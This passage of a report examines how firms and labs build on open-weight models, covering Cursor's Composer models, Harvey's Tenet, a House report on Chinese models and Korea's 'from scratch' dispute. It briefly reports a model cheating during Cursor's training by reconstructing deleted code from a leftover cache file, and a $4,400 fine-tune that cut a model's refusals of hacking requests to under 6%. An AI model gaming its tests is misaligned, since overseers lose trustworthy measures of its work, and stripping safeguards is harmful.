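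In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga (2026) argues that customers are buying a whole service, and that the weights are only one part of it. The service also includes software that lets the model use tools, a search system that gives it current information, enough chips to answer quickly, and a company that is responsible when something goes wrong. A bank or hospital may need a supplier that accepts legal liability, which a downloaded file cannot provide. Customers also build up chat histories, permissions and connections to other software that are inconvenient to move.

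This explanation is persuasive for subscriptions and company-wide contracts. It explains less about OpenRouter, where buyers can easily switch between open and closed models through the same interface. Buyers there may have found closed models better in ways that benchmarks miss, or they may have tuned their prompts to one model and not wanted to start again. Nagle and Yue also met organisations that wrongly believed that using an open model would expose their data to competitors. Most companies also did not compare models continuously. In Microsoft's records, Demirer and colleagues found that even companies using several models usually sent over 90% of their requests to one.

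Price differences between models had little effect on use. Aubakirova and colleagues found that a model priced 10% lower had only 0.5–0.7% more use. Buyers responded much more strongly to price differences between hosts of the same model. Demirer and colleagues estimated that a host that cut its price by 10% gained slightly over 10% more use. Some of that response was automatic, because OpenRouter sends more requests to cheaper hosts by default.

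Open models came to handle most of OpenRouter's traffic in 2026. In Tunguz's latest figures, from *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, they handled 69.1% of the tokens that could be assigned to a named open or closed model. Estimates for 2025 vary but were much lower.

| Study | Period | Open models' share of OpenRouter tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue | May–September 2025 | 21% on average |
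| Demirer and colleagues | January 2025 | 25% |
| Demirer and colleagues | August 2025 | 45% |
| Demirer and colleagues | December 2025 | 25% |
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Late 2025 | About a third |
| Tunguz | 2026 | 69% |

The estimates for summer 2025 are surprisingly far apart for studies of one website. The teams may have classified some models or treated free requests differently. But such differences can't explain a rise as large as the one in 2026, and Taboga found a similar change by another method. The closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in one week of January 2026 and 23% in a week of July. Their traffic still nearly tripled between those weeks, from 4.6 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens, because total use grew almost eightfold.

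The change counts against the idea that habit or misunderstanding would keep buyers on closed models indefinitely. But at the average prices Nagle and Yue found in 2025, open models with 69% of the tokens would earn only about 22% of the revenue. Longpre and colleagues distrust OpenRouter as a guide to the wider market because its users are unusual and it attracts traffic for models that are hard to get elsewhere.

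Those average prices may already be out of date, because the best open models are no longer always cheap. Kimi K3 costs roughly half as much per token as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its strongest closed competitors, but it uses about twice as many tokens as most other models to complete a set of tests. Taboga reports that running one full set cost $2,437 with Kimi K3, 29% less than the $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol but far more than the $640 with the closed model Grok 4.5. Kimi K3 was also less than half as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol. After Kimi K3's launch, demand exceeded Moonshot's capacity, and the company temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers.

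## Companies that build products by further training an open model

Download records show which base models developers start from, but not what they add. Two American companies have described their additions in detail: Cursor, which sells a tool for writing software, and Harvey, which sells AI to law firms. Both can post-train at scale, and both started from weights published by Moonshot AI. Their accounts help distinguish what the weights contributed from what the companies added, but each company chose its own tests, and neither ran a full control, such as giving a second base model the same training.

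### How Cursor made Composer 2

In March 2026 Cursor released Composer 2, a model that writes and repairs software. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) compares possible base models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, Zhipu's GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. The team tested each model's programming knowledge, how well it tracked a long series of edits to a file, and how well it predicted Cursor's private code. Kimi K2.5 answered 83.2% of the knowledge questions correctly, GLM-5 79.2% and DeepSeek 68.9%, but DeepSeek did best on the other two tests. Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 for its generally strong results and because it ran efficiently on the company's systems.

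Cursor's team ignored scores on agent benchmarks, which test whether a model can complete a long task by itself. It had found that reinforcement learning changes those scores so much that they predict little about the finished model, which agrees with the OLMo experiments. The candidates were fairly close, so Cursor would probably have lost little if any one of them had been unavailable. It did need at least one such model, but several companies were releasing them for free.

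Cursor first continued Kimi K2.5's pretraining on a large dataset made up mostly of code. It used most of the computation on passages of up to 32,000 tokens, then extended the length to 256,000 and finished with a short round of fine-tuning. To test whether this stage helped later training, the team made three versions of a smaller Qwen model with different amounts of continued pretraining, then trained each with identical reinforcement learning. Versions that were better at predicting code went on to earn more reward.

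To train Composer 2 with reinforcement learning, Cursor built a close copy of the software its customers use and had the model work on coding tasks inside it, with the same tools. Each attempt ran on its own virtual machine, and each of Cursor's clusters could start more than 500 virtual machines a second. The training rewarded good coding style and clear communication as well as correct code, and penalised wasted effort, most steeply on easy tasks. Long sessions can exceed the amount of text a model can take in, so Composer 2 learned to summarise its progress and continue from the summary.

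During Cursor's training, the model's average score and its best score over several attempts both rose. Yue and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning improved only the average score. Cursor's result, from training at a much larger scale than the academic experiments, is further evidence that longer training on suitable tasks can add ability.

The table compares Composer 2 with its base model. CursorBench uses tasks from the work of Cursor's engineers. SWE-bench Multilingual tests bug-fixing in several programming languages, and Terminal-Bench tests the ability to complete tasks using text commands.

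| Test | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's figure | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 61.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |

On CursorBench, Composer 2 scored between two of the best closed models of the time, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (58.2) and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (63.9). But Composer 2 was trained with Cursor's tools, unlike Kimi K2.5, so some of its 25-point gain over that model may come from familiarity with them. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the gain is 8.6 points using Cursor's measurement of the base model and 0.7 using Moonshot's. Composer 2 improved most at the work Cursor's customers use it for, which is what a product company wants, but this makes the CursorBench gain a poor measure of general ability.

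### How much of the training was Cursor's own

Cursor's launch announcement did not mention Kimi. A developer posting as Fynn found an internal label referring to Kimi K2.5 in a response from Cursor's servers and published it on X. According to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*, co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged the omission and promised to be clearer about the origins of future models. On 20 March Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a post, reproduced by Willison (2026), and said that Cursor's access to the model was authorised through a commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, which hosts and trains models. The discovery depended on a label left in the software, so a more careful company could probably have hidden its base model for longer.

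Cursor vice-president Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base model and the rest into Cursor's own training. If that is right, Cursor used about three times as much computation as Moonshot had used on the base, and starting from Kimi's weights saved Cursor about a quarter of the computation needed to train an equivalent model from scratch. For Alpaca, by contrast, adaptation took only a tiny fraction of the total computation.

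The weights were worth more to Cursor than their quarter of the computation suggests. Cursor also avoided having to go through failed experiments like Moonshot's, collect pretraining data and risk a failed first attempt of its own. A quarter of the computation also doesn't correspond to a quarter of the ability, because the later training depended on the base model.

### Composer 2.5 and the sale to SpaceX

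Cursor started Composer 2.5 from the same Kimi K2.5 file as Composer 2, according to *Introducing Composer 2.5*. Comparing the two versions therefore gives a better idea of what Cursor contributed than comparing either with the base. The score on SWE-bench Multilingual rose from 73.7 to 79.8. Cursor revised CursorBench between the two versions, so the scores on that test are not comparable. According to The Decoder, Cursor said its own training made up 85% of the computation for Composer 2.5. If this percentage and the one for Composer 2 count the base in the same way, Cursor used nearly twice as much computation on its own training for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2.

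Much of the extra work went into creating harder problems, because the model had begun to solve most of the old ones. Cursor used 25 times as many artificial tasks as before. In some, an AI agent removed a feature from a working program, and the model had to rebuild it well enough to pass the program's original tests. The model sometimes cheated, in one case by finding a leftover cache file and working out its format to recover part of the deleted code. Cursor had to build monitoring tools to catch such cheating.

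Cursor also changed how the model learned from mistakes. An attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a single score at the end makes it hard to tell which step went wrong. The team inserted a short hint at the point of the error, such as a list of the available tools, and recorded how the hint changed the model's token probabilities. They then trained the model to produce similar probabilities without the hint.

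Some outside evidence suggests that the result was good. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis ranked Composer 2.5 third on its index of coding agents. But an agent includes the software around the model, so the ranking does not isolate the effect of the training.

When Cursor announced Composer 2.5, it was already training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division, using ten times as much total computation. The partnership had begun in April, a month after Composer 2 came out. On 8 July, Constantin (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* that the companies' first joint model was almost ready. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August, and Cursor (2026) described Grok 4.6, released two days earlier, as an early look at what the companies could build together.

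Within months, Cursor went from adapting someone else's weights to pretraining jointly with SpaceX. Cursor already had engineers who could run very large training jobs, and SpaceX had the chips. SpaceX could have downloaded Kimi K2.5 for free, so the weights cannot be why it wanted Cursor. It more likely wanted Cursor's customers, coding data, training environments and staff, none of which came from Moonshot.

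### Harvey's Tenet

According to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*, Harvey had for years sent its customers' work to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On 20 August 2026 it introduced its own model, Tenet, which it made from Moonshot's much larger Kimi K3 with help from Fireworks AI.

Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* describes about 1,750 training environments, each representing one piece of legal work. In each one, the model received an instruction of about 50 words, written like a request from a law-firm partner, and a set of documents with the relevant issues scattered among them. It had to find those issues and draft a memo or contract. Kimi K2.6, an older open model, then graded the result against an expert checklist of 50 items on average. Harvey paid specialists to write and correct much of this material and used no customer data.

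Harvey used LoRA, the method that hobbyists had applied to LLaMA, but on a far larger scale. It trained on about 150 of Nvidia's B300 chips over two months, or up to 216,000 GPU-hours, compared with 24 for Alpaca. If each chip averaged 10¹⁵ operations a second, the training took 7.8 × 10²³ operations, or about 7% of Kimi K3's pretraining, assuming as before that K3 was pretrained on 17.5 trillion tokens. This estimate is rough, but Harvey clearly supplied a much smaller share of the computation than Cursor did.

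Fireworks AI reported the results below. The Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) counts a task as complete only if the work meets every item on its checklist. APEX Agents tests longer assignments in corporate law, and Redline Bench tests contract negotiation.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Tenet |
|---|---|---|
| LAB | 10.8% | 19.7% |
| LAB Contracts | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| APEX Agents (corporate law) | 58.8% | 74.0% |
| Redline Bench | 49.3% | 55.5% |

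Tenet completed nearly twice as many LAB tasks at about the same cost, $5.92 per task compared with $5.62, but it still failed about four in five. Harvey designed LAB and gave its training environments the same structure, so a gain on LAB is less surprising than one on another company's test. The two-point gain on LAB Contracts amounts to one task, because that test had only 50.

Training accounts for 6.5 points of Tenet's 15.2-point gain over Kimi K3 on APEX Agents. Harvey ran Tenet in its own software but compared it with a published K3 score of 58.8% from a different setup. When Harvey ran the original K3 in its software, the model scored 67.5%, so the other 8.7 points required no training. This comparison is the closest thing to a control in Harvey's main results.

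LAB scores depend just as heavily on the setup. Kimi (2026), Moonshot's website, reports that Artificial Analysis gave the original K3 26.7% on LAB, using different software and a different grader from Harvey's. That is higher than Tenet's score in Harvey's test, although the two figures are not comparable. K3's scores in the two tests differ by more than the gain Harvey reports from two months of training.

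Artificial Analysis also tested Kimi K2.6, which scored 0%. Switching from K2.6 to K3 would have raised a company's score on this test more than Harvey's training of K3 did, though Moonshot may have trained K3 on similar tasks, since LAB is public. For a company in Harvey's position, a new release can improve results more than the company's own training of the previous model.

Tenet came out 24 days after Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, which is too soon for two months of training on those weights. Moonshot may have given Harvey or Fireworks early access, or the two months may include work on earlier models. The 24 days therefore don't measure how quickly a company can turn new weights into a product. Harvey had also been researching open models for six months, so many of its tasks and checklists were probably ready when K3 was released.

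### Base models as replaceable parts

Harvey also uses models from developers other than Moonshot. It trained Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to review the documents in company mergers and to extract information from large collections of contracts, and it used a small Qwen model to search a law firm's past work. In the merger project, GLM-5.2 met 46.1% of the checklist items before training and 60.1% afterwards, running in the same software both times. It improved mainly because it learned to hand more of the reading to other copies of itself.

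Neither Cursor nor Harvey could have obtained the legal tasks and checklists from a weights file. They remain useful when the base model changes, just as the OpenAssistant dataset remained useful across base models in 2023. In that respect they resemble what RAND calls algorithmic insights, although they are data rather than techniques.

Companies can now buy much of the engineering needed to further train an open model. Fireworks generated the model's attempts during Cursor's reinforcement learning and provided the training platform for Harvey. A company with good tasks and enough money can therefore post-train a model with over a trillion weights without building all the systems itself. As a result, an open weights file is useful to more companies than in 2023, and the tasks, expert judgments and customers are harder to replace than the training software.

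Cognition, another maker of coding tools, seems to have done something similar. The newsletter Invenew lists SWE-1.5, the model in Cognition's Windsurf tool, as running on a model from Zhipu (also called Z.ai). Too little detail is available to judge how much Cognition added.

### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They had begun in April by writing to Airbnb and to Anysphere, Cursor's parent company (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). They later added the delivery company DoorDash as a third example.

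Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American servers. One assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and a fine-tuned model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash told the committees that it had made significant use of 25 Chinese model families, defining significant use as spending at least $5,000 on running them. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer. According to Fortune, DoorDash's technology chief, Andy Fang, had said in July that a Moonshot model was better and cheaper.

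Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, summarised a report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) as warning that removing Chinese open-weight models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The comparison is with telephone equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress set up a $5 billion programme to replace. But in the report's foreword, the chairs estimate that replacing an AI model "can take months of work". DoorDash said it would need up to six months to replace a model built into a larger system, but could switch most other uses to another model almost immediately.

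A single company that knows where its models are would therefore probably need months rather than years to remove them. Removing such models from the whole economy could take much longer, because developers rename and adapt them and build them into other products without stating their origin. DoorDash's answer also fits the pattern in the download records.

The chairs also worry that further training can cheaply remove a model's safeguards. Their example, reported by Bot Mutiny, is a recent Zhipu model that could independently build complete tools for breaking into computer systems. An estimated $4,400 of work cut its refusals of harmful requests from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. Someone who wants to misuse a model needs far less training capacity than Harvey does, because the weights already contain the dangerous ability.

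Supporters of open models argue that companies would lose a cheaper option without them. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, told Axios (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026) that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. Augusto Marietti, who runs the software company Kong, said use of open weights had surged because the leading closed models were too expensive. The chairs largely accept this explanation for why companies choose Chinese models. Their recommendations include building competitive American open models and barring Chinese ones from federal systems and sensitive infrastructure.

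The two sides differ more over what happens if Chinese developers stop releasing open models. The chairs note that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Companies could keep running the weights they already have, but would find it harder to get a better base model for their next product. In the latest ranking the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Without new Chinese releases, a company like Harvey might have to build on a weaker model or go back to paying for access to a closed one.

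## Laboratories that can train their own models: what they took from open releases

Laboratories that can pretrain a competitive model could also download the files that Cursor and Harvey did. If RAND's distinction between weights and algorithmic insights is right, the published methods should have been more useful to these laboratories than the weights. Most of them did use other developers' designs to train new weights. But several also used others' weights for particular tasks, and in some cases outsiders found out only by chance.

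### Mistral and LLaMA's authors

Two of LLaMA's fourteen authors, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, left Meta to found Mistral with Arthur Mensch, a DeepMind researcher. Mistral AI dates its founding to April 2023 and its first hire to 5 June. The company raised €105 million the following week without a product, as Taylor (2023) reported in *A.I. company raises record $113 million just a month after being founded*. In their pitch to investors, since posted online as *Mistral.AI Strategic Memo* (2024), the founders claimed that their experience would make training 10 to 100 times as efficient as with public methods.

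Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, on 27 September and did not build it on LLaMA. Mensch told Gil in *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI* that people were building on LLaMA-7B but that it "wasn't good enough". The team therefore collected its own data, wrote its own training code and trained the model on about 500 chips within roughly four months. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles et al., 2023) reports that the model beat the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 on every test the team ran. It solved 52.2% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 34.3% for the larger model. The two were almost level on factual questions, probably because a small model has less room to store facts.

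The makers of Alpaca and Vicuna had LLaMA's weights but none of the researchers who built it. Vicuna-13B was still not far behind the chat version of Mistral 7B on MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored out of ten. It got 6.57 to Mistral's 6.84, while Alpaca-13B got 4.53. When people voted between anonymous answers, Vicuna-13B came out slightly ahead of Mistral's model. But the Berkeley imitation experiments had found that this kind of fine-tuning left LLaMA's knowledge and reasoning roughly unchanged. Mistral could improve the base model itself, while Vicuna's makers had to wait for Meta to release a better one.

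It is unclear how much of Mistral's success came from its founders' knowledge, because Jiang and colleagues do not state how much text they trained on. If the final run used 500 GPUs for a month, it took 360,000 GPU-hours, over four times as many as LLaMA-7B. Much of Mistral's advantage may therefore have come from extra computation, and no public evidence supports the promised factor of 10 to 100. MosaicML had also matched LLaMA-7B by May without any of LLaMA's authors. The founders' experience clearly did persuade investors and help a new company build a working training system in a few months.

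Other companies also hired people who had worked on LLaMA. TechRepublic's *Will Meta's Retention Issues Put Its Llama AI in Jeopardy?* reports that only three of LLaMA's fourteen authors were still at Meta, and that others had gone to Anthropic, Cohere and Thinking Machines Lab. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that much critical knowledge about AI exists only in the heads of staff. Even if Meta kept LLaMA's training code private, it could not stop the people who wrote it from writing something similar elsewhere.

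### Borrowed designs

The Chinese start-up 01.AI released its Yi models in November 2023. *Yi* (2024), its technical report, states that the code is based on LLaMA's and lists a few changes, such as a more efficient form of attention that Meta had used only in its largest Llama 2 model. (Attention is the part of the network that lets it draw on earlier tokens.) But 01.AI trained the weights from scratch on 3.1 trillion tokens of English and Chinese. By the 6 × N × D rule, Yi-34B took about 6.3 × 10²³ operations, slightly more than LLaMA-65B. 01.AI paid for this pretraining even though it could have started from the weights of Llama 2, which Meta had offered free for commercial use since July 2023.

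01.AI attributed Yi's performance mainly to its data. The company passed web pages through rules that removed spam and repetition, then through trained filters that scored their quality, coherence and safety, and it threw out far more text than RedPajama's developers had. For fine-tuning, its engineers used fewer than 10,000 examples and checked each one by hand. None of this work was in Meta's files. 01.AI took from LLaMA a design that was known to work and that existing software could run with few changes.

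DeepSeek also followed LLaMA's design closely in its first general-purpose models, but trained its own weights on 2 trillion tokens. It then developed its own, more efficient design, which it used for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. Moonshot adopted that design seven months later for Kimi K2. Moonshot's report, *Kimi K2* (2025), compares the two models.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 61 | 61 |
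| Total weights | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion |
| Weights active for each token | 37 billion | 32.6 billion |
| Experts in each layer | 256 | 384 |
| Experts chosen for each token | 8 | 8 |
| Attention heads | 128 | 64 |

Moonshot made these changes after small experiments. Increasing the number of experts while still using eight per token let a model reach the same error with about 13% less computation. Doubling the number of attention heads, each of which compares tokens in its own way, reduced the error by only 0.5–1.2%. But on a text of 128,000 tokens, going from 64 heads to 128 would have raised the computation needed to run the model by 83%. Moonshot chose 64 because it wanted a model for long agent tasks.

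It also changed the optimiser, the procedure that decides how far to move each weight after an error. Moonshot's choice, Muon, learned more from each token than the usual one but caused a new problem. To decide how much attention one token should pay to another, a head computes a score

s = q · k / √d,

where q and k are lists of d numbers that the head calculates from the two tokens using weight matrices W_q and W_k. In a trial with a 53-billion-weight model, some scores rose above 1,000, which can make training collapse. A standard remedy did not work with the form of attention Moonshot had taken from DeepSeek, so it had to invent another. After each update, the training software checks the largest score S in each head. If S is above 100, the software multiplies both matrices by √(100/S). A score of 400, for example, halves both matrices, which brings the score back to 100. (The real procedure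 treats some parts of the matrices differently.) Moonshot then trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a single sudden jump in the error.

Moonshot could have got the numbers in the table from DeepSeek's released files alone, but it had to find out for itself which features mattered, how the design would behave with a different optimiser, and what to train it on.

K2's pretraining took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly fewer than V3's. At DeepSeek's reported cost per operation, that would cost about $5 million. Moonshot could have saved roughly that much in chip time by starting from V3's weights if it had kept V3's design, but it evidently thought a new design was worth the money.

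### Why laboratories start again

Some obstacles to building on another laboratory's weights are technical. Developers choose a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, before pretraining, and the network then learns a row of numbers for each entry in the tokenizer's vocabulary. LLaMA's vocabulary of 32,000 entries included few Chinese characters, so its tokenizer often needed three tokens for a single character. 01.AI built a vocabulary of 64,000 entries instead. Its Yi-34B model uses 7,168 numbers for each entry, so the table of these rows alone has about 459 million weights. Anyone who gives an existing model a new tokenizer has to retrain this table and adapt every later layer to text that is split differently.

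The size and design of the network are also hard, but not impossible, to change. 01.AI made one of its own models deeper by adding layers and continuing its pretraining. The South Korean company Upstage used the same technique in 2023 to make a 10.7-billion-weight model called Solar from Mistral 7B.

In 2025 NVIDIA cut the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 down to 253 billion weights and released the result as Llama-Nemotron Ultra. It used software to test faster substitutes for each layer and pick a combination that ran fast with little loss of quality. NVIDIA then trained the smaller model on about 150 billion tokens to recover lost quality, roughly 1% of the text Meta had used for the original, and post-trained it to reason. NVIDIA could pretrain large models itself, and had released one with 340 billion weights in 2024. It reused Meta's weights because it wanted a model of about that quality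 that ran more efficiently on its chips. When it wanted a substantially different architecture for later Nemotron models, it trained them from scratch. DeepSeek similarly reused Qwen and Llama for the small distilled reasoning models that accompanied R1, but built its main models on its own weights.

Another problem is that nobody outside the original laboratory knows what a model was trained on. Even Moonshot's comparatively open release of Kimi K3 left out the training data, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. A laboratory that continues the pretraining may repeat text the model was already trained on, which improves it less than new text would and can lead it to memorise. In a trial for K2, a model trained ten times on the same encyclopedia text answered 23.8% of factual questions correctly, compared with 28.9% for one trained once on each of ten rewordings. The laboratory also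 can't tell whether a model scores well on a benchmark because the test was in its training data, as seems to have happened with Qwen.

Some releases don't include a suitable starting point for further training. The European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* entry lists only the finished model, with no base-model weights. Cursor continued K2.5's pretraining anyway, though Moonshot may have supplied a base model privately.

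These obstacles mostly disappear when a laboratory builds on its own weights. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how Moonshot made K2.5 by continuing K2's pretraining on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images, nearly as many as it had used the first time. Moonshot already had the tokenizer it wanted and knew exactly what data K2 had been trained on. A weights file is thus worth a good deal to a capable laboratory that also has the records of how the model was made, and much less to a competitor who has only downloaded the file.

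Laboratories also have a commercial reason to train from scratch. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot argued in that report that open developers had concentrated on post-training base models of about a trillion weights. If this continued, their models would grow more alike and fall further behind the best closed ones. Moonshot gave K3 a larger network and a new architecture, which it claims produces 2.5 times as much intelligence per unit of computation, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). A company that wants to try a new design like this has to train its own weights, because no existing model's weights will fit it.

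### Inkling and the use of open models as teachers

Thinking Machines Lab, the company of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. The model has 975 billion weights, with 41 billion active for each token, and the company pretrained it on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. *Inkling* (2026) reports that the model's arrangement of experts largely follows DeepSeek-V3's. Inkling differs from most current models in how it keeps track of word order and in having small additional components in each layer that mix information from neighbouring tokens. Raschka, who writes about model architectures, noted that the company had published no experiments isolating the effect of those components.

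After pretraining Inkling, Thinking Machines fine-tuned it on examples written by Kimi K2.5 and other open models, then began reinforcement learning. A base model may succeed too rarely on long tasks for reinforcement learning to work, and training on examples from a capable model gets it past that stage. The company says this step took a small fraction of the computation and that most of the rest went into reinforcement learning, with over 30 million attempts at problems.

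The finished model outscored its teacher on many tests but not all. The scores below come from Inkling's model card and include those of GLM-5.2, one of the best open models at the time.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Inkling | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing software) | 50.7 | 54.3 | 62.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (computer tasks) | 51.3 | 63.8 | 82.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 87.9 | 87.2 | 89.5 |
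| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 50.2 | 46.0 | 54.7 |
| SimpleQA Verified (facts) | 36.9 | 43.9 | 38.1 |

Inkling's pretraining took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, or roughly $19 million at DeepSeek's cost per operation. For coding, the company would have done better to download GLM-5.2, although that model probably did not exist when the work began. The company said it wanted its own model because it needed one that handled audio well and because it sells a service for customising models. It also trained Inkling to answer questions that other models might censor.

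The company also learned from the project how to make its next model. Thinking Machines previewed a smaller version, Inkling-Small, with 12 billion active weights, and reports that improvements to the pretraining data and recipe let it equal or beat the full model on many benchmarks. If so, this is a clear example of what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call a generative advantage, which the company could not have gained by fine-tuning GLM-5.2.

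Meta may have used open models in much the same way. In December 2025 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta was distilling from Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen while training a new model. This is weaker evidence than Thinking Machines' own account, but it is plausible, because closed developers usually forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, while many open licences allow it. A laboratory with its own chips can also use an open model to generate millions of examples without paying per token. The weights are therefore useful to it even when the open model is worse than the one it hopes to build.

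### South Korea's dispute over "from scratch"

South Korea has made training from scratch a condition of public funding. The government committed 530 billion won (about $390 million) to five companies developing large models, with reviews every six months until two remained, according to TeckNexus' *South Korea Sovereign AI Strategy*. It aimed to reduce the country's dependence on foreign AI. The science ministry stressed that a fine-tuned foreign model would not count as domestic, Digital Today reported.

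Around the turn of 2026, outsiders accused three of the five of borrowing from Chinese models. The head of another Korean start-up suggested that Upstage had derived its 100-billion-weight Solar Open from Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air. Upstage responded on 2 January by showing training logs and copies of the model saved during training at a public session in Seoul, according to KoreaTechDesk. The accuser apologised. Such records are good evidence of whether a model was trained from scratch, because a model that starts from random weights makes far larger errors at first than a fine-tuned one.

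The case against Naver Cloud was stronger. Its model included a vision encoder, the part that turns images into a form a language model can use. The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models* reported that the encoder's weights closely matched those of one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Analysts had compared them by cosine similarity. If u and v are two lists of weights, this is

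cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when the lists are proportional to each other and normally close to 0 for large matrices from separate training runs. The measure can mislead. Some small sets of weights start at 1 in almost every model and stay positive, so they look alike in models with no connection, and the accusation against Upstage had relied largely on weights of that kind. Naver did not deny using the encoder. It described it as a compatible tool that it could replace with its own later.

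On 15 January the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud and, according to Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026), gave the encoder's weights as the reason. AJP's *Korea's indigenous AI model project faces debate over use of open-source components* had reported the day before that the plan was to drop only one company, but NC AI was eliminated too. SK Telecom advanced with LG and Upstage. Critics had said that its model partly resembled DeepSeek's, and the company replied that the similarity was in the code for running the model. In practice, then, a company could stay in the contest if its model resembled another in design or code, but not if it used someone else's trained weights.

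Naver could train language models but still took one component ready-made because it was convenient. The companies that trained everything themselves had a strong financial reason to do so, however useful the foreign weights might have been, so the contest does not show that reuse is bad engineering. The government presumably made the rule because it expected some contestants to be tempted to use those weights.

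### Reuse that laboratories do not disclose

Penalties of this kind also give companies a reason to keep quiet about what they use, and some had already done so. When 01.AI first released Yi, it had renamed two of the components it shared with LLaMA, and it restored the original names after outside developers noticed the match. Mistral retrained Llama 2 for some early customers, but this became public only after the model leaked under the name Miqu. In the K2 report, Moonshot says it used "a large language model" to reword its training text, but does not name the model in that description.

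A company may disclose its sources in one document and omit them from another. Thinking Machines named Kimi K2.5 in its announcement, but the synthetic data section of its *Training Data Documentation* says only that the company generates and uses such data. In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) found almost nothing of interest in that document and thought the model card was much shorter than those of other American laboratories.

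How easily outsiders can detect reuse depends on what a laboratory took. They can read an open-weight model's architecture from its files and compare its weights with those of earlier models, as they did with Naver's. Long further training or deliberate changes would make a copied model harder to recognise, and training on another model's outputs may leave no clear trace. The evidence that capable laboratories train their own weights is therefore fairly good for open models. These laboratories probably train on the outputs of open models more often than is publicly known.

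Outsiders can't make either comparison for the leading closed models, because they don't have the weights or the design. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have the least to gain from starting with an open model, since it would be weaker than their own. They could still use one for simple tasks such as filtering or rewording training text, and outsiders probably wouldn't know.

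## Other leaks and users who ignored licences

A laboratory that secretly builds on someone else's weights risks its reputation and sometimes its funding. Others with less to lose have used leaked files, or downloaded public files and ignored the licence. These cases are closer to theft than an ordinary open release is. The table compares three more leaks with LLaMA's.

| Leak | Code and method available | Main users | What they built | Owner's own public release |
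|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI's image model, October 2022 | Company code in the leak, plus the company's account of its method | Hobbyists | Models for anime-style pictures | By September 2024 |
| LLaMA, March 2023 | Sample code and a detailed paper | Students, hobbyists, start-ups | Chatbots, programs for home computers | Llama 2, four and a half months later |
| Miqu, January 2024 | Almost none | Hobbyists | Models for role-play and stories | Never |
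| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Meta's 92-page paper, on release | Probably very few | Nothing distinct from work on the official copy | About a day later |

### NovelAI's image model

NovelAI is a paid service that generates stories and pictures. In October 2022 its image model appeared online with some of its source code. Its owner, Anlatan (2022), sent GitHub a takedown notice that November, complaining that a user was distributing its "model and development code" for the second time. The files included code from a private repository that the user had no permission to access, which makes this the closest of the four cases to theft. The notice listed 23 copies of the user's project, and Hugging Face's *takedown-notices* include one from NovelAI dated eight days earlier.

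NovelAI made the leaked model by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.4, a free image generator with open weights, on anime pictures. According to the tutorial site AiTuts, NovelAI used millions of images, whereas the makers of Waifu Diffusion, then a popular free alternative, had used 300,000. Hobbyists could evidently fine-tune an image model, but not on that scale. The leak therefore saved them a large fine-tuning job, but not the pretraining, because the pretrained model was already free.

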